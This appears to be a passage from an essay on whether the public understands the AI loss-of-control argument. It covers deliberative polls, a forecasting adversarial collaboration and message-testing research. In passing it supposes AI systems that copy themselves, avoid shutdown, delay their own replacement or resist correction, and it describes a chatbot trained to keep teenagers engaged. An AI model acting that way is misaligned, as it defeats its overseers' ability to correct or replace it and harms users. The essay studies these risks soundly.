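The American polls on AI from autumn 2026 seem to show a public at Yankelovich's second stage. They found widespread alarm, but people who say they are concerned about human survival haven't necessarily considered what they would give up to reduce the danger. A slowdown might delay new medicines, for example, or help a country that didn't slow down. In Yankelovich's terms, someone who wants strict limits on AI and also expects all its benefits on schedule is still at the stage of wishful thinking.

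Considered judgement is different from comprehension. Yankelovich looked for stable, consistent opinions that take account of the consequences. Ruth could explain all five steps of the loss-of-control argument and still be unrealistic about what people would have to give up to act on it. Another person might think hard about how much risk to accept in exchange for new medicines but rely on experts for the claim that there is any risk.

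According to the website Managing Wholes, Yankelovich rejected the assumptions that people make up their minds once they have the relevant information and that experts help the public learn by debating each other. If he was right about debates, the Harvard audience might have gained more from an hour of discussion among themselves.

His stages come from a career in polling, not from experiments, and he conceded that some of them overlap. But he did make a testable prediction, that resistance to health care reform would grow as people learned what it involved. Support for President Clinton's plan fell over the next two years, and the plan failed in Congress. This fits the prediction, although opponents had also spent heavily on advertising against the plan.

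### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll tries to fit some of this working through into a few days. James Fishkin, who now leads Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, came up with the idea in 1988. The procedure is roughly this:

1. A polling company surveys a sample chosen to resemble the population. It invites some of these people to take part and keeps others as a control group.
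2. Participants get a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it beforehand.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, often of about ten, and agree on questions for the experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants and the control group answer the survey again.

Many of these polls now take place online, where software runs the discussion, limiting each speaker to 45 seconds and prompting people who haven't spoken, according to democracy.community. Fishkin says the format overcomes "rational ignorance", in which voters have little reason to study an issue because a single vote among millions is so unlikely to matter, by putting people in groups of about ten, where each voice does matter.

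Citizens' panels and citizens' juries use similar methods but are usually smaller and longer, and they end with recommendations their members work out together. In 2019, two juries of 18 people each met for five days in Coventry and Manchester to decide when an AI system should have to explain its decisions, even if that makes it less accurate. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but valued explanations more in hiring and criminal justice. This was the kind of weighing Yankelovich had in mind. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 people, chosen by lot, for three weekends to advise on European AI policy.

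Deliberative polls could easily measure comprehension, because their organisers already question people before and after the deliberation and have a control group. Some also test knowledge. NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* describes a poll on reforming American democracy that asked participants about both their opinions and their knowledge of the issues.

### Deliberation about AI

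In one of the largest deliberative polls on AI, held over a weekend in October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. Participants considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared the participants with 1,108 people who answered the surveys but did not join the discussions.

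In all four countries, participants came to see AI more positively. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. These results measure endorsement. The opinion question closest to a test of knowledge was whether participants agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but by only 3 or 4 in Brazil and Germany. The statement is true, but someone could agree with it after the briefing without knowing how the bias gets in. Chang and colleagues tracked knowledge gains separately, but the agenda was about chatbots, so even a large gain would not show that participants could follow the loss-of-control argument.

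YouGov, the polling company, recruited the participants from panels of volunteers, and fewer than one in ten of the people it interviewed took part, though Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative of their countries. The control group had also said they were interested, which makes the comparison fairer. But 39% of those invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants may have been keener than the control group. The share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys. Some people may have warmed to AI because they had tried it, regardless of the arguments.

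A controlled study by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin, found a similar change. Participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific cases, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL). The researchers present this as experimental evidence that knowledge and support go together. The control group makes the study good evidence that taking part raised support, but it can't show that knowledge was the reason. Participants also joined a discussion, where other people's opinions may have swayed them.

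Two more recent Stanford polls dealt with AI systems that make decisions or act for people. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about things like jobs, health care and housing. Another 340 people were in control groups. Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, reports that a month later 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, in a forum that involved Microsoft, Meta and four other companies. The second subject is much closer to loss of control, because people who have to decide what an agent may do without permission have a practical reason to ask what it might do to finish its task.

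Organisers of a deliberative poll on the loss-of-control argument could use the five steps and the main reply to each as the briefing, and add the questions about the warehouse agent to both surveys. But because participants get a briefing, a discussion and a session with experts together, organisers couldn't tell which of these caused any change. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest and found that opinions changed more while the jurors were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. That was a single jury of 12 people, but it raises the possibility that a good briefing alone would teach people nearly as much as the full poll. Organisers could test this by giving a third group the briefing without the discussion.

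Researchers who measure understanding in a deliberative poll would need to account for its small discussion groups. If one person in a group explains a step in the argument well, the other nine may all answer correctly, and if someone gets it wrong, all of them may pick up the mistake. A poll of 1,500 people in groups of ten therefore provides less evidence than 1,500 people learning separately.

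### Eight weeks between opponents

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and had them argue for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, meaning that opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

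The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Both sides then debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, compared with about one hour for the Harvard audience. This is how their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 changed:

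| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Average at the start | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their average fell, so there was no clear shift in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six cited events outside the project, saying that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

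Such stubbornness isn't unusual, even among scientists who design experiments together to settle a dispute. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, participants in such projects reported that beliefs had changed in about 34% of responses, that they had not in 24%, and that it was complicated in 41%.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but would lower it to 6.2% if some reassuring event happened. If they give that event a 20% chance, then to be consistent they must raise their forecast to 29.7% if it doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected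 to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

Looking for cruxes is good practice in comprehension, because people have to work out which claims their conclusion depends on. The search also showed that the two sides had different doubts. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the intended aims. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so their best cruxes were mostly about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

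### Whether each side could state the other's reasons

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They concluded that each group could summarise the other's case well, and much of what participants wrote supports this. One sceptic even captured the other side's irritation, beginning a summary of its case with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding" and then complaining that the sceptics had no good answer on instrumental convergence.

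The match was not complete, though. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the sceptics' own arguments into six groups, and the concerned participants' summaries of them into four:

| Sceptics' own argument | In the concerned participants' summary? |
|---|---|
| Many separate things would have to go wrong | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| The case for danger is mostly theoretical | Yes |
| People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control | Yes, in the form that people will have time to stop dangerous systems |
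| There is too little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | Not as a separate argument |
| 2100 is too soon | Not as a separate argument |

The omission of the argument about what AI would want is important, because that argument gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would have dangerous aims at all. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics, in turn, had left out the first argument on the concerned side's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. But the full report quotes only one concerned participant making that point. Participants could also list only three arguments, so they may have known others and left them out because they thought them weaker.

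Rosenberg and colleagues compared the two sets of answers themselves and describe no scoring rubric. They didn't run an ideological Turing test, so no concerned participant judged whether a sceptic's summary could pass as one written by the concerned side. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and the researchers accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding than being able to summarise an argument. The survey came only at the end of the eight weeks, so it is unclear how much anyone learned during them. The sceptics had all taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament that covered AI risk, so they may have known the arguments already.

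When asked for the best arguments for concern, one sceptic wrote that a "super-sentient" AI would be a significant risk in itself. The sceptic may have meant only "extremely intelligent". But if they thought the danger depended on machines having feelings, they still had a basic misunderstanding after 80 hours of argument. The researchers could have found out by asking a transfer question, such as whether a warehouse agent with no feelings would have any reason to delay its own replacement.

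## Whether understanding changes agreement, and whether to aim for it

The sceptics and the worried researchers who argued for eight weeks could mostly state each other's reasons, but their forecasts stayed far apart. Ranney and Clark's readers learned how global warming works and became only slightly more willing to accept it. If good explanations change minds so little, people who want new laws on AI may decide that explaining is a waste of time, but people who want the public to judge for itself may not care whether minds change.

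### Knowledge and attitudes to science

For decades, many scientists and officials believed that people opposed new technologies because they didn't understand them, a view critics call the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested it with 193 national surveys from 40 countries, most of them conducted between 1989 and 2004. The surveys included true-or-false questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and opinion questions, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, and checked whether people who knew more science also viewed it more favorably.

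On average they did, but only just. The coefficient was 0.08, so if one person scores a standard deviation higher on the quiz than a similar person, we would expect their attitude to be only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. The relationship also depended on the subject, as these predictions from the researchers' model show:

| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
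| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Science as a solution to environmental problems | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |

General knowledge barely predicted people's attitudes to genetically modified food, and knowledge of genetics predicted them slightly better. By analogy, knowing the loss-of-control argument may affect people's opinions of AI risk more than knowing about technology in general. But all four numbers are small, and they come from surveys that can't show whether knowledge changes attitudes or people who like science learn more of it. The surveys also tested isolated facts, such as whether lasers use light, rather than the ability to follow an argument.

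The pattern holds well beyond the original 40 countries. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries. If attitudes to AI followed this pattern, people who knew more would be more favourable to AI, and so probably less worried. AI risk campaigners generally expect the opposite. An average can also hide strong opinions on both sides. Allum and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be either strongly for or strongly against it.

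### When people who know more disagree more

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, found a split of this kind over climate change. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate its risk from 0 to 10 and tested them on basic science and arithmetic. Overall, test scores were almost unrelated to concern. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, less concerned people averaged 12.6 correct answers out of 22, and more concerned people averaged 12.3.

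The researchers then divided people by their values. Those who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk at 7.4 on average, while those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom rated it at 3.15. People with higher test scores were slightly more concerned in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less concerned in the second (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among people with the highest scores, and the same happened with nuclear power.

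Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is rational for each person. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends. Colleagues might avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who frets about warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. On their account, people who reason well are better at finding evidence for whatever their group believes. The researchers describe this interpretation as provisional and say it needs experiments. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have since argued that such results have a simpler explanation, which is that people judge new evidence by what they already believe, whether or not they care about fitting in.

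The word "polarizing" in the title is also rather strong for correlations this small. Knowledge didn't bring the two groups closer together, but nearly all of the difference between them came from their values. Within each group, test scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in concern, while the two groups differed by more than four points out of ten.

The test also covered topics such as electrons and antibiotics, not the causes of climate change. In 2016 Jing Shi and colleagues surveyed people in six countries and found that those who knew more about the causes were more concerned, even after accounting for their values. This fits better with the small gains in acceptance that Ranney and Clark found. General cleverness may help people defend their side, while specific knowledge of a mechanism moves them a little towards the conclusion it supports.

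Whether understanding the arguments about AI risk leads people to agree with them depends largely on whether opinions about the risk become tied to political identity. A reader who commented on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, feared that some campaigners' plans would turn the issue into a left-wing cause and lose the American right. Kahan and colleagues argue that better explanations alone will not settle a dispute once people take sides by identity. They advise using speakers from different cultural groups and presenting policies in ways that don't threaten anyone's values.

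### Whether explaining a policy makes people more moderate

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, thought people hold extreme views partly because they overestimate what they know. They extended Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on zips and toilets to policies such as a flat tax and sanctions on Iran. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies from 1 to 7, explained step by step how two of them would work, and then rated their understanding again.

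After people explained how policies worked, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45. The researchers also measured how extreme people's opinions were, as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 to 3. Among people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. To check whether these people had felt obliged to back down after a poor explanation, the researchers asked another group for their opinions only afterwards, and that group averaged 1.19. In a second experiment, with 112 people, opinions became more moderate when people explained how a policy worked but not when they listed reasons for their position. In a third, people who had explained a policy gave less money to campaign groups.

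Other researchers couldn't reproduce the main part of this result. FORRT's register of replications lists two attempts in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* and marks both as failures. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the second experiment twice in 2021, with 306 and 405 people. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their opinions were as extreme as before. A repeat of the donation experiment also failed. Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that opinions were more extreme when people put their understanding into words.

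The replications involved far more people than the original experiments, so they deserve more weight. Hong Kong had just been through a bitter political conflict, which may explain why the result there went in the opposite direction. Only the drop in self-rated understanding holds up. If a pollster asked Owen to write down how an AI system could escape human control, he would probably realize he didn't know, but there is no good reason to expect him to worry less afterwards.

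### Whether reasoned opinions last longer

Understanding could still matter if it makes opinions last. Petty and Cacioppo's two-route model predicts that opinions people form by thinking about arguments will last longer than opinions they pick up from a speaker's fame or manner.

Some experiments support the idea that opinions last longer when people form them by thinking about the arguments. In 1980 Shelly Chaiken had students read a persuasive message and told some of them that they would discuss its topic later. These students responded to the number of arguments, while the others responded to how likeable the speaker was. About ten days later, the students who had expected a discussion had kept more of the change in their opinions. In 1992 Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. An advertisement changed both groups' opinions of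 a product by similar amounts, but the change lasted longer among those who enjoy thinking. When both groups read two opposing messages on another subject, the second message also did less to undo the first among those who enjoy thinking.

The delays were short and the topics mostly low-stakes. Haugtvedt and Petty couldn't assign people to enjoy thinking, so something else about the people who do might explain the difference. Thinking about arguments also differs from understanding them, and neither experiment tested whether people could explain what they had read.

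People can also keep new opinions for months without learning an argument. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers mostly encouraged people to think about times when others had judged them for being different. By contrast, most of the effect of the fact-filled AI conversations about British policy faded within months.

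Merely asking people for reasons seems to have little effect on their opinions. Jack Blumenau asked a random half of a British sample to give reasons before stating their opinions on six political issues. According to the political science website PoliSciData, this had very limited effects on how stable, consistent or polarised the opinions were. But people can give reasons they already had, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when they learn new ones.

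### Knowledge of AI and worry about AI

Evidence on AI itself is harder to interpret because researchers have measured different kinds of knowledge. Field linked familiarity to less scepticism, but measured familiarity by asking experts to rate their own knowledge. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel published studies of the public in 2025, some of which tested participants' knowledge. They found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them, even though they tended to find it less capable, less ethical and a little frightening.

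In that research, ignorance was associated with both enthusiasm and fear, so education may not push opinion in one direction. The tests covered how AI works and what it is used for, not the loss-of-control argument. To find out whether understanding that argument changes concern, a researcher would have to teach it to a random half of a sample, test both halves on it, and ask about their concern immediately and again some months later.

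### The case for mobilisation

Some supporters of AI regulation think it would be a mistake to wait for the public to learn the argument. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should try to mobilise people politically, starting with harms they already care about. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want stronger rules on AI.

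In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Many were worried about AI, but they ranked it below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. The researchers argue that when voters don't treat an issue as important, companies and officials mostly decide it among themselves. They therefore think politicians will act on AI only if many people demand it.

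They give several reasons for not leading with extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death and may respond to them by clinging to their existing beliefs. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic even if they understand it. They engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Finally, three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news that a teenager had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot.

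The psychology is the weakest part of this argument. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred it from research on other subjects, and some of that research is in doubt. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories together failed to reproduce a classic finding about how people react to thoughts of death. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines also raised concern slightly, and most people who changed their estimates at the Harvard event raised them. This suggests that at least some people don't shut such warnings out.

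Campaigns about nuclear war seem to be a counterexample, because *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had a large public impact. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that the danger wasn't abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but it also implies that people might take AI catastrophe more seriously after seeing smaller disasters.

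### What the message test measured

The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

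Survey researchers call this best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. If people chose at random, a message would be picked as best and as worst about 875 times each, and would score 0. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 700 / 3,500, or 0.2. The method has an advantage over ordinary ratings because people can't call everything "very important".

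Jobs came first and children second. Weapons did moderately well, while existential risk got the lowest score overall. Existential risk ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups, although the abstract says it came last in every demographic group.

A ranking of messages doesn't show how much they differ in their effect on what people do. Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 25% after reading about extinction. The jobs message would rank higher, but both would be very effective. The ranking would be the same if the figures were 3% and 0.1%. The test can't distinguish these cases because the researchers didn't show anyone a real petition and had no control group that saw no messages.

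Averages may also be the wrong measure. A movement needs some people who care a great deal, and a message that most people rank last could still produce them. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community itself to act, though they consider its members unusual.

Even the winning theme may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, one bad message could also give a whole theme a low score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero. The test also took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown in 2026, which may have made loss of control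 feel less remote.

None of this measured comprehension, and the messages weren't meant to teach the loss-of-control argument.

### From jobs to loss of control

Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk. They expect pressure over everyday harms to produce rules that also help with larger ones, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They concede that it might not happen. Politicians could satisfy an angry public just by setting age limits on chatbots.

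A commenter on the Transformer article made the more basic objection that losing a job to AI and losing control of AI are different problems. A system can put thousands of people out of work while doing exactly what its owners want. A law that paid for retraining would help the workers but do nothing about step two or step four of the argument. Audits might address those steps, depending on what the auditors looked for. So whether mobilisation over jobs reduces the risk of losing control depends on somebody, at some stage, understanding the difference.

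### The case for comprehension

One argument for aiming at comprehension is that it respects people. If the evidence on AI risk is disputed, a campaigner who explains the reasons lets people decide for themselves, including that the campaigner is wrong. Someone who only looks for the wording that gets the most signatures could promote a false claim the same way. This is a moral argument, so experiments can't settle it. But talking to people about their jobs isn't disrespectful if the threat is real. The argument applies more to a campaigner who talks about jobs only because messages about extinction test badly, and doesn't tell people that.

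Another argument is that people who understand a claim will not drop it the first time someone argues back. Some evidence supports this, though not from studies of AI. Students who heard both sides about Soviet bombs were much harder to persuade otherwise a week later than students who heard only one. In 1961 William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis got similar results with beliefs that nearly everyone holds, such as that people should brush their teeth after meals. People who had read objections along with answers to them resisted a later attack much better than people who had read only supporting arguments.

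But both experiments measured whether people kept an opinion, which isn't always a sign of understanding. If Thorstad gave Ruth a sound objection and she dismissed it, she would be showing loyalty to her conclusion. Someone who understands the argument should resist bad objections and accept good ones. To test that, researchers would have to give people both kinds and see whether they could tell the difference.

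The third argument is that comprehension helps people tell relevant policies from irrelevant ones. Owen, thinking of his film, might support a ban on humanoid robots. Ruth would ask whether a proposed law requires anyone to check what a system does when people try to correct it. The best evidence again comes from climate change. When Ann Bostrom and her colleagues interviewed Americans in the early 1990s, many confused global warming with the hole in the ozone layer. Some therefore wanted to ban aerosol sprays, which would have done very little about carbon dioxide. We can only infer that comprehension would improve people's choice of AI policy, but this would be easy to test by asking them which of ten proposed laws bear on the argument and why.

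### Voters who use shortcuts

One could reply that democracies still function even though most voters never master the arguments on any issue. Legislatures passed clean air laws, for example, without waiting for the public to learn atmospheric chemistry.

Voters may not need to understand a policy in detail to vote as they would if they did. In 1988 Californians voted on five long, technical, rival measures to reform car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like people who had studied them.

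Shortcuts don't always work this well. In 1996 Larry Bartels compared American voters with better-informed people of similar age, income, religion and other characteristics. He estimated that being fully informed would have changed the average voter's chance of choosing a given presidential candidate by about ten percentage points. Some, but not all, of these changes cancelled out across the country.

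Shortcuts probably work less well for AI. The insurers' position was useful because everyone knew what they wanted. AI companies have warned about the dangers of their own products, called for regulation and raced to build more powerful systems, so a voter can't easily tell what it means when one of them supports a law. Independent experts also disagree with one another. The reply is right that it would be unrealistic to expect every voter to know the five steps, but some people outside the field may still need to know them, because shortcuts work only when someone a voter trusts has done the thinking.

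### Different aims for different audiences

Sociologists in the 1940s found that news often influenced voters indirectly, through people in their communities who followed politics closely and talked about it. If the same is true of AI, campaigners could explain the full argument to people many others listen to, such as journalists, teachers and officials, and give everyone else a short message and a clear request.

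Trippenbach and colleagues also think campaigners should target particular audiences, but based on their willingness to act. They recommend two groups from the five-country survey. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, protest more than average and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians" are older and better off, and worry more about society than about themselves. Both groups follow the news closely, so they might also sit through a longer explanation, but the researchers didn't test that.

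Some advocates would rather frighten people first to get their attention and explain afterwards, but the explanation may never come. Yankelovich thought the media and politicians were much better at raising alarm than at helping people work through an issue. An alarming first message might also give people the wrong idea of what causes the danger, which a later message would then have to correct.

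A single message could also serve both aims. Take a warning to parents about chatbots:

> The company wanted a friendly companion for teenagers. It trained the chatbot to say what kept them talking, which isn't always good for an unhappy teenager. Nobody told the chatbot to do harm. You can ask your representative to require independent tests before companies release products like this.

The example is invented. It is about children, the theme that came second in the message test, and it covers most of step two. A parent who follows it learns how training on a poor stand-in for the real aim can go wrong, and can see why tests before release might help. They would still need steps three and four to understand why a more capable system might resist being fixed.

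A researcher could compare this message with one that only says chatbots endanger children, and with one that sets out all five steps. Every participant could sign a real petition and would then answer the questions about the warehouse agent. The results would show whether explaining the argument reduces the number of signatures, and by how much.
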